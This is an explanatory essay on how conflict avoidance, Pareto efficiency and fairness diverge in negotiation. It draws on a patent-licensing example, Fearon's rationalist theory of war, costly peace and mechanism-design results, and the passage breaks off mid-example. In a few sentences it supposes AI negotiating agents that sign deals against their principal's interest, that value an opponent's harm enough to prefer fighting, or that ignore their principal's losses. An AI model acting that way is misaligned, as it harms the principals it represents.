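# Conflict avoidance, Pareto efficiency and fairness: where the three standards disagree

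## Conflict, efficiency and fairness defined on one example

In a negotiation, parties whose interests partly conflict try to settle on an outcome that each of them will accept. Economists and game theorists judge such outcomes by several standards. Conflict avoidance requires that the parties not end up harming each other or, on a looser reading, that they not part without a deal. Pareto efficiency requires that nobody could gain more without somebody else losing. Fairness concerns how the parties divide the gains. The three often go together, because fighting usually wastes resources that the parties could have shared, but a peaceful agreement can still be inefficient or unfair.

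This now matters in practice because people have begun to hand such decisions to AI agents, which act with some autonomy for a principal (the person or organisation they work for). In early 2025, Hammond, Chan and colleagues wrote in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that groups of such agents were still fairly rare but were already trading million-dollar assets, and they expected large numbers of agents to serve as personal representatives.

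Suppose that two such agents, acting for different principals, always reach a deal. Their agreement rate, the share of negotiations that end in a deal, is 100 per cent, but their deals could still waste half the possible gain, or be ones that a principal would have done better to refuse. There is some reason to worry about this with current language models. *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit in the curriculum of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, describes them as "very accommodating and not very strategic", and an accommodating agent may accept almost any terms. The unit predicts that this will change, since developers have a financial incentive to build agents that are strategic and hard to exploit. These are general remarks in a teaching text, with no measurements behind them, so they justify looking beyond the agreement rate but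 little else.

### Six ways for one dispute to end

Two companies, A and B, each own a patent that the other needs, and each sends an agent to settle terms. Payoffs are in millions, with A's first.

- **Fight (0, 0).** They sue each other until the legal costs have eaten everything they would have earned.
- **Walk away (2, 2).** Each sells a simpler product that avoids the other's patent.
- **Wasteful equal deal (4, 4).** They sign a clumsy licence that opens only some of the markets to them.
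- **Efficient equal deal (6, 6).** They sign a full licence in both directions.
- **Efficient lopsided deal (10, 3).** A, which has the better factory, makes the full product alone. B collects a fee of 1 and goes on selling its simpler product.
- **Deal below B's outside option (11, 1).** B takes the same fee and also withdraws its simpler product, which costs B 2 and brings A only 1 more.

A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no deal. A real lawsuit needs only one plaintiff, but assume for now that either side can always get 2 by leaving, so both have an outside option of 2. The zone of agreement is the set of deals that leave every party at least as well off as its outside option. Here it contains (4, 4), (6, 6) and (10, 3), but not (11, 1), because B would be better off leaving. The zone can be empty. If a third company had offered B 7 for its patent, no deal on the list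 would match that, and the two agents would serve their principals properly by leaving without signing.

An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no available alternative makes one party better off and none worse off, and the set of all such outcomes is the Pareto frontier. The wasteful equal deal is not efficient, since the full licence is better for both companies. The frontier consists of (6, 6), (10, 3) and (11, 1). Efficiency depends on which alternatives are available, and here the companies can choose only among the six outcomes in the example, with the fee fixed at 1. If they could set any fee, A could make the product alone and pay B enough to leave each of them with 6.5, and the full licence, which gives each 6, would no longer be efficient.

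Joint surplus is the total gain of all parties over their outside options, where gains can be added, as they can with money. The outside options total 4 here, so the joint surplus is the total payoff minus 4. A fairness standard is a rule that picks out one division of the gains, or a range of divisions, as the right one. Philosophers and economists have proposed several competing standards. The table uses the simplest, which is equal gains over the outside options. Because both outside options are 2, equal gains here also mean equal payoffs. If B's outside option were 5, the full licence at 6 each would still give equal payoffs, but A would gain 4 and B would gain 1.

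| Outcome | Payoffs (A, B) | Avoids destructive conflict? | Deal? | Pareto-efficient? | Equal gains? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 0, 0 | No | No | No | Yes (both lose 2) | 0 |
| Walk away | 2, 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes (both gain 0) | 4 |
| Wasteful equal deal | 4, 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 8 |
| Efficient equal deal | 6, 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 12 |
| Efficient lopsided deal | 10, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 13 |
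| Deal below B's outside option | 11, 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 12 |

The bottom row is peaceful and efficient, yet B would have had twice as much by walking away. It can be efficient because going back to (2, 2) would give B 1 more but leave A with 9 less, so walking away is not a Pareto improvement on it. The bottom row is not a Pareto improvement on walking away either. Being on the frontier and being an improvement on no deal are separate properties that are easy to confuse. The bottom row and the efficient equal deal differ only in the column for equal gains, so an evaluator who recorded only peace, agreement, efficiency and the total would give them identical marks.

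Fighting, however, satisfies equality, since both companies lose exactly 2. An agent that cared only about equal gains would choose going to court over the unequal deal, even though the deal leaves both sides richer, B by 3. Few people care only about equality. Those who defend equal division usually mean equal division of a gain worth having, which adds a second standard.

The lopsided deal, (11, 1), has the largest total. If the parties move to it from the full licence, B loses 3 and A gains 4, so A could compensate B in full and still be 1 ahead. Economists call this a Kaldor-Hicks improvement. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists it as a weaker notion of a cooperative outcome than a Pareto improvement, because the transfer from the better-off party need only be hypothetical. B loses 3 unless A actually makes the transfer. By the same test, the lopsided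 deal is also an improvement on walking away, since A gains 9 and B loses 1.

### Comparing one party's payoff with the other's

Adding A's payoff to B's, or checking that the two have gained equally, makes sense only if a unit is worth the same to both. Suppose B is a small company close to insolvency, and each million matters ten times as much to it as to A. Weighting B's payoffs accordingly turns its 2 into 20, its 6 into 60 and so on. The totals, in the order of the table, are now 0, 22, 44, 66, 40 and 21. The efficient equal deal is far ahead of the lopsided one, and the deal below B's outside option is now just below walking away. The full licence, which gave both sides equal gains before the weighting, now gives A a gain of 4 and B a gain of 40.

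The Pareto column doesn't change at all. B still prefers the full licence to the wasteful one and still prefers leaving to the bottom row, and those preferences are the only facts about B that the test requires. Any rescaling that keeps each party's own order of preference gives the same frontier and the same zone of agreement. Joint surplus and equal gains do depend on the exchange rate between the parties. (Some fairness standards avoid the comparison, at the cost of other assumptions.)

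The example uses money because it supplies a common unit, though equal sums of money are not always equal benefits. Other cases may have no obvious unit, as when two states bargain over a border. A researcher who tests AI agents by giving each a private scorecard in points sets an exchange rate between the agents' benefits when writing the scorecards, and the final totals depend partly on that choice.

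Pareto efficiency avoids the difficulty by leaving many comparisons open. Six outcomes make fifteen pairs, and in nine of those one outcome is at least as good for both companies and better for one of them. The other six pairs are unranked, and each includes one of the two unequal deals. Even the wasteful equal deal and the lopsided deal are unranked, since B prefers 4 to 3. Pareto efficiency therefore leaves undecided exactly the pairs on which A and B want opposite things, and some other standard has to settle those.

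### What counts as conflict

The word "conflict" has at least four meanings in this field, and which outcomes count as conflict depends on the meaning used. In the loosest everyday sense, any failure to agree is conflict, including both the fight and the walk-away. "Breakdown" is a better name for this. Only the fight is a "destructive conflict", which is a breakdown in which the parties harm each other or spend resources fighting, so that both do worse than if they had simply walked away.

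Evidence about breakdown does not necessarily apply to destructive conflict, or the reverse. In a test where two agents haggle over a price and can only sign or leave, neither can damage the other, so the test measures breakdown. If no price is acceptable to both agents (an empty zone of agreement), breakdown is the correct result. Theories of war and of threats concern destructive conflict, as does "conflict avoidance" when used as one of the three standards.

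Some writing about very capable AI systems uses a third meaning, in which a conflict counts only if the people judging it consider it costly, whatever the systems themselves want. Usually this makes no difference, since a war that destroys useful things is bad for combatants and onlookers alike. It matters when a party values the other's harm. Suppose training left A's agent valuing B's losses so much that it preferred the fight to every deal on the list. Then no alternative would be better for both agents, and the fight would be Pareto-efficient by their own preferences. Outsiders would still call it a waste, and so, presumably, would company A's shareholders. The third meaning therefore matters when someone has to decide whose judgement a test should follow.

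Hammond and colleagues define conflict most broadly, as any outcome off the Pareto frontier in a mixed-motive setting, where the agents' goals partly overlap and partly clash. The definition covers lawsuits and wars, but also the depletion of a shared fishing ground. In the patent example, it covers the fight, the walk-away and the wasteful equal deal, even if the two sides part on good terms. It excludes the deal that leaves B with 1, which is efficient. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that others often use the word more narrowly, but they chose this definition to separate failures between agents with different goals from miscoordination between agents that share one. That is reasonable for a catalogue of failures, but "inefficient" would be a clearer word for these outcomes, because calling them conflict makes conflict avoidance another name for efficiency and hides the cases where the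 two standards disagree.

### Where the question arose

In the 1990s, computer scientists designing negotiating programs were already using Pareto efficiency to judge deals between artificial agents. Two research agendas from 2020 called for work on cooperation and its failures in AI, and both describe those failures as value that the parties lose or never gain. One of them, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), sets out a programme at the Center on Long-Term Risk for preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation among AI systems powerful enough to change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton calls these failures "potentially-catastrophic inefficiencies". They include destructive conflict, coercion and social dilemmas, in which choices that make sense for each party leave everyone worse off. Clifton warns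 that losses from bargaining inefficiencies may grow massively with the parties' capabilities.

Clifton proposed a "peaceful bargaining strategy" as a remedy, meaning one that avoids destructive conflict and that rational agents prefer to a strategy that leads to it. In the patent dispute, every outcome except the fight meets this standard, even the deal that leaves B with 1, since B would get 0 from a fight. Clifton saw that many divisions would usually qualify, and suggested that the parties commit in advance to a common formula for choosing among them. The scheme fails, Clifton warned, if each side brings a different formula. Here a fairness standard serves to prevent conflict, whether or not B could call the resulting split just.

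The agenda by Dafoe and colleagues, published that December, has a wider scope that includes everyday problems such as self-driving cars merging in traffic. It concerns situations in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. In a footnote, Dafoe and colleagues suggest thinking of cooperation as a set of actions that is Pareto-superior to some other set the parties might have taken. In that sense, moving from walking away to the wasteful equal deal is already cooperation, though the deal brings in only half of what the full licence would. They treat fairness mainly as a matter for institutions, and observe that the cooperative arrangement may break down when people see a division of rewards as unfair.

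Coercion is hard to classify in these terms. Clifton lists it among the inefficiencies, and argues that carrying out a threat wastes resources much as going to war does. But a threat that works never has to be carried out. Suppose B is no longer guaranteed 2 by leaving, and A threatens to sue if B tries to leave. B would now get 0 by leaving and 1 by signing, so B signs. No resources are wasted in court, and the outcome lies on the Pareto frontier.

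## Why conflict is usually inefficient, and when avoiding it is worse

When a threat fails and the parties fight, both pay, and the case for treating conflict avoidance as part of efficiency rests on that cost. The best-known version of the argument comes from political science. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states go to war when both could do better by settling. His subject was war between states, but the reasoning carries over to any dispute in which the parties could either fight over something or divide it. It has four premises:

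1. Fighting costs both sides something, and neither enjoys it for its own sake.
2. The parties can divide whatever they are disputing, so they can also divide what they save by not fighting.
3. Both know roughly how a fight would go and what it would cost.
4. Each would keep to the deal afterwards.

If fighting is costly and the prize is divisible, some deal is better for both sides than a fight. If the parties also have the knowledge to find that deal and the trust to stick to it, anyone who wants efficiency must also want to avoid conflict.

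### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B both claim a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins it with probability 0.6 and B wins it otherwise, and each side loses 15 in the fighting. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 from a war, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25. Together they can expect only 70, because they lose 30 by fighting. Any peaceful division that gives A more than 45 and B more than 25 is better for both, so A's share can be anywhere between 45 and 75.

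Fearon called the set of deals that both sides prefer to war the bargaining range. If the prize is scaled to 1, *p* is A's chance of winning, and *c*A and *c*B are the two sides' costs, the range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B. Its width is the combined cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more deals that both sides would prefer to fighting. A change in A's chance of winning moves the range without widening it. If each side's cost is 0.15 and A's chance of winning is 0.3, for example, A's share must lie between 0.15 and 0.45. Baliga and Sjostrom quote an earlier statement of the idea by Brito and Intriligator, who wrote in 1985 that wars are usually "Pareto inferior outcomes", since the expected loser could compensate the expected winner.

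All of this compares what the parties expect before the fight. If A fights and wins, it ends up with 85, more than any deal in the range would have given it, and it may have no regrets. But war is also wasteful in hindsight. The war left A with 85 and B with −15, whereas they would have had 100 and 0 if B had handed over the whole prize.

Many scholars have explained war by saying that each side expected the benefits to exceed the costs, and some wars do seem to leave a side better off. Fearon objects that these explanations compare war with doing nothing, when they should compare it with a negotiated deal. Suppose that A holds 30 of a prize worth 100 and B holds 70. A expects 45 from a war, so it does better by attacking than by doing nothing. But B could offer A 50, which is better for A than war and leaves B with 50 instead of the 25 it would get from war. Both sides do better under this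 deal than in a war, but B ends up with 20 less than it had before, so the argument doesn't guarantee that B keeps its original share.

The result holds whether the parties are indifferent to risk or dislike it, and disliking risk widens the range of settlements both prefer to war. Suppose each side values money by its square root, so that four times the money is only twice as good, and that war costs nothing. A's 0.6 chance of winning 100 is then worth the same to A as a certain 36, and B's 0.4 chance is worth a certain 16 to B. Both would rather settle if A's share is between 36 and 84.

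A party that loves risk may prefer the gamble of war to any certain share. Fearon compared such a leader to a compulsive gambler and doubted that there had been many, with Hitler as a possible exception. But even two such parties could avoid war by drawing lots for the whole prize, with 60 tickets for A and 40 for B, and save the 30. Lots also work for prizes that can't be split. Fearon reports that Mafia bosses seem to have avoided costly internal wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts. Custom and domestic politics often rule such schemes out. In the quarrel over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian War, for example, Fearon argues that having the rival princes take turns as king would have broken too many conventions to work.

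### What peace and efficiency leave open

Every division that gives A between 45 and 75 avoids war, and each is Pareto-efficient because the parties share out the full 100. Someone who asks only for peace and efficiency therefore has no reason to choose between 46 for A and 54 for B, and 74 for A and 26 for B, although B gets more than twice as much under the first division.

The ends of the range depend on power. If B would lose 35 from fighting instead of 15, it could expect only 5 from a war, and A's share could go as high as 95. This is because B is easier to hurt, even though it has done nothing to deserve less.

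Peace doesn't guarantee efficiency either. Suppose A and B hand the prize to a joint commission that uses up 20 in running costs, then split the remaining 80 into 48 and 32. Both do better than in a war, so the deal would pass Clifton's test for a peaceful bargaining strategy. But a plain 60/40 split would have saved the 20. Since war destroys 30, a settlement can waste almost 30 and still be better than war for both sides, and anyone who checks only whether the parties fought can miss that loss.

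### Walking away destroys nothing

Refusing a deal is different from fighting over it, and most of the argument so far doesn't apply to it. Suppose a machine is worth 60 to its seller and 50 to a buyer. At a price of 55, each of them loses 5. At 70, the seller gains 10 and the buyer loses 20. Every price hurts at least one of them, so the zone of agreement is empty and they should not trade, though an agent instructed to close deals might sign anyway.

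A sale at 70 also shows a problem with judging by efficiency alone. If the only options are no sale or a sale at some price, no other option would help the buyer without hurting the seller, so the bad sale lies on the Pareto frontier, like the patent deal that left B with 1. If the buyer could also give money away, a gift of 15 with no sale would be better for both, because the seller would gain 15 instead of 10 and the buyer would lose 15 instead of 20. No sensible buyer would agree to either, and the freedom to leave protects the buyer from both.

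Fearon thought that scholars were wrong to assume that rational states often face this kind of deadlock before a war. Deadlock is common in trade but should be rare in war, because of where the outside options come from. In the dispute over the prize, each side's outside option is a chance of winning the same 100. The two chances add up to 1, so the two outside options add up to 100 minus the cost of the war, which always leaves room for a deal. In the sale, the seller's 60 and the buyer's 50 come from two separate uses for the machine, so the buyer's figure can be the lower one, which leaves no price that both would accept.

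War can still look like deadlock if the two sides disagree enough about the odds. In one of Fearon's examples, two sides bargain over $100 and each can go to war at a cost of $20. If each is certain that it would win, each holds out for $80, and no deal satisfies both. They can't both be right, so a range of better deals exists even though they don't see it. (Private information is one reason why they might not.)

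Walking away can be wasteful too. In the patent dispute, the companies would be 8 worse off in total if they walked away than if they signed the full licence. But that loss is a forgone gain, and no general result guarantees that two negotiators have any surplus to gain. Someone who criticises a refusal therefore has to show that there was a deal worth taking, while someone who criticises a fight can usually assume there was one, unless one of the premises fails.

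### Parties that want the fight

Fearon's one exception to the claim that war is always wasteful in hindsight is that states might enjoy fighting for its own sake, "as a consumption good". *Rationalist Theories of War* also observes that if political communities go to war for war's sake, there is no puzzle about why they failed to agree.

Enjoyment of fighting makes war efficient only if it outweighs the combined costs of both sides. If the fight were worth 20 to A, war would be worth 65 to A and 25 to B, and any division that gave A between 65 and 75 would still be better for both. If the fight were worth 40 to A, war would be worth 85 to A and 25 to B, a total of 110, so no division of 100 could give both sides as much.

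Wanting the other side to do badly is different from enjoying the fight, and it is less of an obstacle to a deal than one might expect. Suppose that A counts every point B receives as half a point off its own score. A will then settle for no less than 55, instead of 45, but B will still accept any deal that leaves A with 75 or less. As A's spite grows, the least that A will accept rises towards 75 but never reaches it. At 75 and 25, B is as badly off as it would be after a war and A has 30 more, so if A only wants B to have little, a harsh deal serves A better than a war. In the patent dispute, a hostile agent could prefer the fight to every deal only because none of the few deals on the list was as bad for B as the fight.

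The range of divisions that both sides prefer to war can vanish when both are spiteful. Suppose each counts a point for the other as two points off its own score. A then values the 60/40 division at 60 − 80 = −20 and war at 45 − 50 = −5. B values the division at 40 − 120 = −80 and war at 25 − 90 = −65. Both prefer war, and no other division would satisfy both, since A would need at least 65 and B at least 45 of the 100 points. If both sides are equally spiteful, the range vanishes once each cares more about the other's points than about its own, even though war destroys 30 points of the prize.

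This matters for AI agents because developers choose what to reward. If a developer rewards an agent for its lead over an opponent (its own score minus the other's), the agent is exactly on that line. Two such agents would be indifferent between war and a 60/40 split, and under any other split one of them would rather fight. If each agent were rewarded only for its own score, the range of splits that both prefer to war would be 30 points wide.

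When the parties really prefer fighting to any deal, avoiding conflict would leave at least one of them worse off by its own standards. Better communication and firmer guarantees don't help, because there is no deal they would all accept. Only a change in what the parties want, or an outsider with a different view of the costs, can provide a reason for peace.

War can also happen when the people who decide on it don't bear its costs. Fearon left this case out of his theory, although he thought it very important in practice. Suppose that neither side's leader bears any of the cost of war, and each would gain prestige worth 5 from fighting. A's leader will hold out for 65 and B's leader for 45, so no deal satisfies both, although the citizens on both sides would be better off with 60 and 40 than with war. An AI agent that negotiates for a principal could be in the leader's position if its training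 gave it no reason to care about the principal's losses.

### When peace costs more than war

So far we have assumed that peace is free, but it often isn't. If each side could attack the other, each may need an army to deter the other. Suppose each side must spend a total of 20 on arms over many years to keep the peace on a 60/40 division, and that a war now would settle the matter and end the need for arms.

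| Outcome | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed peace | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| War | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Armed peace, 20 each on arms | 40 | 20 | 60 |

Each side gets 5 less from armed peace than it expects from war. No other division would make both sides prefer armed peace, because it leaves only 60 to share and they expect a total of 70 from war. Unarmed peace would be better for both sides than war or armed peace.

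Coe's doctoral dissertation, *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012), developed this into a general explanation of war. Coe argued that earlier models assumed peace was free and so missed the possibility that it could cost more than war. An expensive peace leads to war on its own if, and only if, keeping it would cost the parties more than fighting. In the example, peace costs 40 and war costs 30, so the condition holds. The cost of war must include any costs of peace that would continue afterwards. If the winner still had to spend 12 on garrisons, the war would cost 42 and the condition would fail.

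Even when peace costs less than war, the cost of arming makes agreement harder to reach. If arms cost each side 14, peace costs 28 in total, slightly less than war. But A will refuse any share below 59 and B will refuse to give A more than 61, so the range of shares both would accept shrinks from 30 points to 2.

Coe identifies three sources of costly peace and uses each to explain a historical war. The most obvious is arming, which Coe illustrates with the Iraq War that began in 2003. After the Gulf War of 1990–91, the United States tried to contain Iraq with economic sanctions, troops at nearby bases, no-fly zones and weapons inspections, all of which cost money year after year. On Coe's account, war came when the United States judged that containment would cost more than fighting. The second source is outside pressure, where other countries impose penalties that only a decisive change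 would lift. Coe applies this to the civil conflicts in Iraq under sanctions in the 1990s. The third, which Coe calls predation and uses to explain the American War of Independence, is extracting tribute or taxes that discourage people from producing.

These cases show that the mechanism could have been at work, but not how often it is. Coe fitted each model to the war it was meant to explain. The costs that matter are also those leaders anticipate, so a government that underestimates the cost of a war can meet the condition by mistake, and the war then leaves both sides worse off than the peace it replaced. The totals in the table cover only A and B. A neighbouring country that would have to shelter refugees might reasonably prefer that A and B kept paying for their armies.

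Coe's explanation implies that outsiders can prevent such a war and still leave both sides worse off. Suppose they impose sanctions that raise each side's cost of fighting in the example from 15 to 25. War is then worth 35 to A and 15 to B, so both settle for armed peace, which is worth 40 and 20. Each side is 5 worse off than if it had fought the war at the original cost. The intervention would help the parties only if it also lowered the cost of peace, for example by letting both disarm.

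Coe's argument doesn't make war efficient in general, because unarmed peace would still be more efficient. Coe argues that the parties end up in a costly peace for the same reasons that cause war. Either they lack information about each other or they can't rely on each other's promises. A side that disarms has to trust the other not to attack. If that trust is impossible, only costly peace and war remain, and war is the more efficient of the two.

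Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) uses a model to show how the costs of deterrence can build on themselves. Two states choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms deter attack, but they also help a state get its way on other disputed issues, so both states would gain by agreeing to limit them. They can do so only within what Fearon calls the "war constraint", which requires that neither state come to prefer attacking to living with things as they are. A state that spends more on arms has less left to enjoy in peace, so attacking becomes more tempting and the other state has to arm further to deter it. This happens even if each side knows exactly what the other wants, so it doesn't depend on the mutual suspicion that usually features in explanations of arms races.

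The losses in this model therefore arise while the states are at peace. Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, so they would count such a peace as conflict because it is inefficient, but if only fighting counts, the states have successfully avoided conflict. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) extends Fearon's model to cases where the states fight, and finds that their welfare first falls and then rises as attack gains an advantage over defence.

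Whether armed peace is worse than war also depends on what else peace makes possible. In the working paper *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025) model two countries that arm and then choose between war and a settlement. War ends spending on arms and secures the winner's gains, but it can be destructive and it stops trade. In the example, if trade were worth 10 to each side, armed peace would bring them 50 and 30, and both would again prefer it to war.

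### Promises that a rising party won't keep

The remaining premise, that each side would keep to the deal, can fail even if both sides know everything about each other and neither wants a war. Suppose the prize is worth 100 in each of two years, and whoever wins a war keeps it for the remaining time. A has a 0.3 chance of winning now but will have a 0.9 chance next year. Each side still loses 15 if they fight.

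If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 15 = 125. If B waits, A can offer it at most the whole 100 this year. Next year B's chance of winning will be only 0.1, and it would expect 10 − 15 = −5 from a war, so A can take everything and B will give way. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 to B, so B attacks. A expects 0.3 × 200 − 15 = 45 from that war. A deal giving B 130 and A 70 over the two years would have been better for both, but A would have to hand over 30 next year, when nobody could make it do so.

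Fearon argues that in a preventive war, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it fears a later attack. He saw the same problem in the Winter War of 1939, when the Finns refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because they expected Stalin to use them to press for more.

An advantage for whoever strikes first can have a similar effect. If A would win with probability 0.8 by striking first but only 0.4 if B struck first, A could expect 65 from a surprise attack and B could expect 45 from its own. These add up to 110, so no division of 100 would give both sides enough to hold back. In Fearon's model, this happens when the gap between the two probabilities (here 0.4) exceeds the combined cost of war as a share of the prize (here 0.3). He doubted that this had ever caused a war on its own. Even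 in July 1914, when European leaders greatly valued striking first, he found no sign that they reasoned in this way. He thought it more likely that such advantages narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept and make other problems worse.

Lotteries have the same problem, because the loser of a draw must give up a prize it could still fight for. Coe credits Robert Powell with showing that disputes over indivisible prizes are fundamentally commitment problems.

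A preventive war is inefficient if the 130/70 deal counts as an available alternative, but not if the only alternatives are deals that A would actually keep. An outside enforcer, such as a court with power over both sides, would make that deal available and the war clearly inefficient. Without one, the rising side can sometimes solve the problem by giving away part of its new strength before it can use it. Fearon suggests that the European powers did something like this when a state that had gained territory allowed its rivals compensating gains, which left them with less reason to attack.

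## Private information and the cost of guaranteeing agreement

Fearon's argument also assumes that both sides know roughly how a fight would go and what they would lose by fighting. Negotiators often don't know this, because each has private information, facts that only it knows, such as the lowest price it would accept or the real strength of its army. Each can gain by lying about these facts. A rule that removes the gain from lying usually has to let some deals fail that would benefit both sides, so a breakdown that looks wasteful afterwards can happen even under the best rule available beforehand.

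### Why honesty requires some deals to fail

Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives an example in which a seller owns an object worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to a buyer. Each knows their own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. Both can gain from a sale in three of the four equally likely cases, all except the one where the seller's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20.

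Suppose a mediator asks each of them in private for their value and, whenever the buyer's is higher, sets the price halfway between the two. This rule rewards lying, even though it looks fair. If a seller whose value is 0 expects the buyer to be honest, telling the truth earns the seller 10 from a buyer who values the object at 20 and 50 from one who values it at 100, an average of 30. Claiming 80 loses the first sale but earns 90 from the second, an average of 45. A buyer whose value is 100 has the same reason to claim 20. In one equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone), sellers who value the object at 0 and buyers who value it at 100 each lie 60 per cent of the time, and the object is sold in only 36 per cent of meetings.

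The mediator can do better by blocking some sales on purpose. If just one party claims to be reluctant (a seller at 80 or a buyer at 20), the mediator lets the sale go through with probability 5/6, at a price equal to the reluctant party's value. An eager seller then expects 33.33 whether they tell the truth or claim 80, so lying no longer brings any gain. Two-thirds of meetings end in a sale, and one in twelve ends without a sale even though both parties could have gained from one.

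Suppose the mediator has blocked a sale between a seller who values the item at 0 and a buyer who values it at 20. Both would still gain by trading at 10. But if parties expected the mediator to relent, eager ones could safely claim to be reluctant, and they would stop giving the honest reports that the rule depends on.

No other procedure would miss fewer worthwhile sales, and Myerson's proof of this uses the "revelation principle". For any way of bargaining and any equilibrium in it, a mediator could collect the parties' true values, work out what they would have done, including any lies, and put that result into effect. The parties had no reason to change their strategies in the original bargaining, so they have no reason to lie to the mediator. So if no rule with honest reporting can get the failures below one in twelve, no form of haggling can either.

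### Judging efficiency at different moments

*Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six concepts of efficiency. The concepts differ in when the parties' welfare is judged and in whether a rule must give people a reason to be honest.

Every blocked sale is inefficient when judged after all the facts are known ("ex post"). But the rule with the 5/6 chance is efficient, among rules that give the parties no reason to lie, when judged before either party knows its own value ("ex ante"). It gives each party an average gain of 16.67, and no other such rule gives both more.

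Negotiators are usually between these two moments, at what economists call the interim stage, when each knows its own facts but not the other's. A seller who knows the object is worth 80 gains nothing from the 5/6 rule, which never pays that seller more than 80. That seller would prefer a rule that completes the sale only half the time but gives the reluctant party the whole gain. Under that rule, reluctant parties expect 5 instead of 0, and eager parties expect 25 instead of 33.33. A worthwhile sale fails to happen in a quarter of all meetings, three times as many as under the 5/6 rule. Neither rule is better for every kind of buyer and seller, so both are efficient at the interim stage.

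A researcher who writes private scorecards for two AI agents knows both scorecards, but each agent bargains knowing only its own. Counting every missed gain as a mistake sets a standard that no procedure could meet as long as each agent pursues its own score.

### Myerson and Satterthwaite's result

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved a general version for values that can fall anywhere in a range. The seller's and buyer's values are independent, and their ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure beforehand who values the object more. Both are indifferent to risk. No outsider contributes money, and either side can decline to take part if, knowing its own value, it expects to lose. Under these conditions, no procedure transfers the object to the buyer in exactly the cases where the buyer values it more.

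Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If they traded whenever the value exceeded the cost, they would trade in half of all meetings and produce an average surplus of 1/6 per meeting. A buyer with value 0.6 could pretend to have value 0.59, pay what such a buyer pays and get the object as often (59 per cent of the time), while valuing it 0.01 more. To be honest, the 0.6 buyer must therefore expect to gain about 0.0059 more than the 0.59 buyer does. Adding up these steps from zero, a buyer with value *v* must expect to gain at least *v*²/2, which is 0.18 for this one. Averaged over all buyers, that comes to 1/6. Sellers need another 1/6 by the same reasoning. Together they must gain 1/3 on average, but the trades produce only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

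Without the outsider, the best rule allows a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. Under this rule, 28 per cent of meetings end in a sale, and these sales produce 84 per cent of the possible surplus. The lost sales are the least valuable, with an average gain of about 0.12, compared with 0.5 for the sales that go ahead.

Real bargainers could reach this result without a mediator. In a game that Chatterjee and Samuelson studied, the buyer and seller each name a price at the same moment, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of the cost plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two-thirds of the value plus 1/12. With a cost of 0.4 and a value of 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48. They don't trade, even though neither has made a mistake and any price between 0.4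 and 0.6 would have suited both.

It is easy to design rules with a higher agreement rate, and one of them is to force a sale at 1/2 every time.

| Rule | Agreement rate | Average surplus | Share of possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect trade, all facts known | 50% | 0.167 | 100% |
| Best voluntary rule with honest reports | 28% | 0.141 | 84% |
| Price of 1/2, either side may refuse | 25% | 0.125 | 75% |
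| Forced sale at 1/2 | 100% | 0 | 0% |

The forced sale is as likely to move the object to someone who values it less as to someone who values it more, so the gains and losses cancel on average. A buyer who values the object at 0.2 and must pay 0.5 loses 0.3. If both sides can refuse the same price, only a quarter of meetings end in a sale, but those sales capture three-quarters of the possible gains. For other distributions, McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value.

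The loss from private information depends on the details and is sometimes zero. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a case in which the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, where a price of 2 with a right to refuse allows every worthwhile trade. Their result also depends on each party being free to stay out after learning its own value. If two companies could bind themselves before learning their values, a rule devised by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet would give them efficient trade without a subsidy, although some would regret signing once they learned their values. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, examined how this timing affects what contracts can achieve. Most real negotiations also cover several issues at once, and Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, notes that economists have done little work on those when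 the private facts concern each issue separately. The 84 per cent figure therefore shouldn't be applied to other settings, though there too the right number of agreements may be well below the number of cases in which a deal was possible.

### When peace can be guaranteed

Because war is costly, both sides in a crisis know that some settlement would be better for both, even if neither knows which. If the costs of fighting are the only private information, peace can be guaranteed. For example, if both sides know that A would win with probability 0.6, a 60/40 division satisfies both whatever their costs, because neither can expect more from a war than its chance of winning. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), showed that with this kind of uncertainty some ways of bargaining never lead to war, and that in all of them the payoffs cannot depend on what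 each side privately knows.

Uncertainty about strength makes agreement harder to guarantee. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100, and each is strong with probability 1/2 and weak otherwise. A strong side beats a weak one with probability 0.9, and equal sides have even chances. If it fights, a strong side can therefore expect 90 against a weak opponent and 50 against a strong one, an average of 70, minus its cost of fighting.

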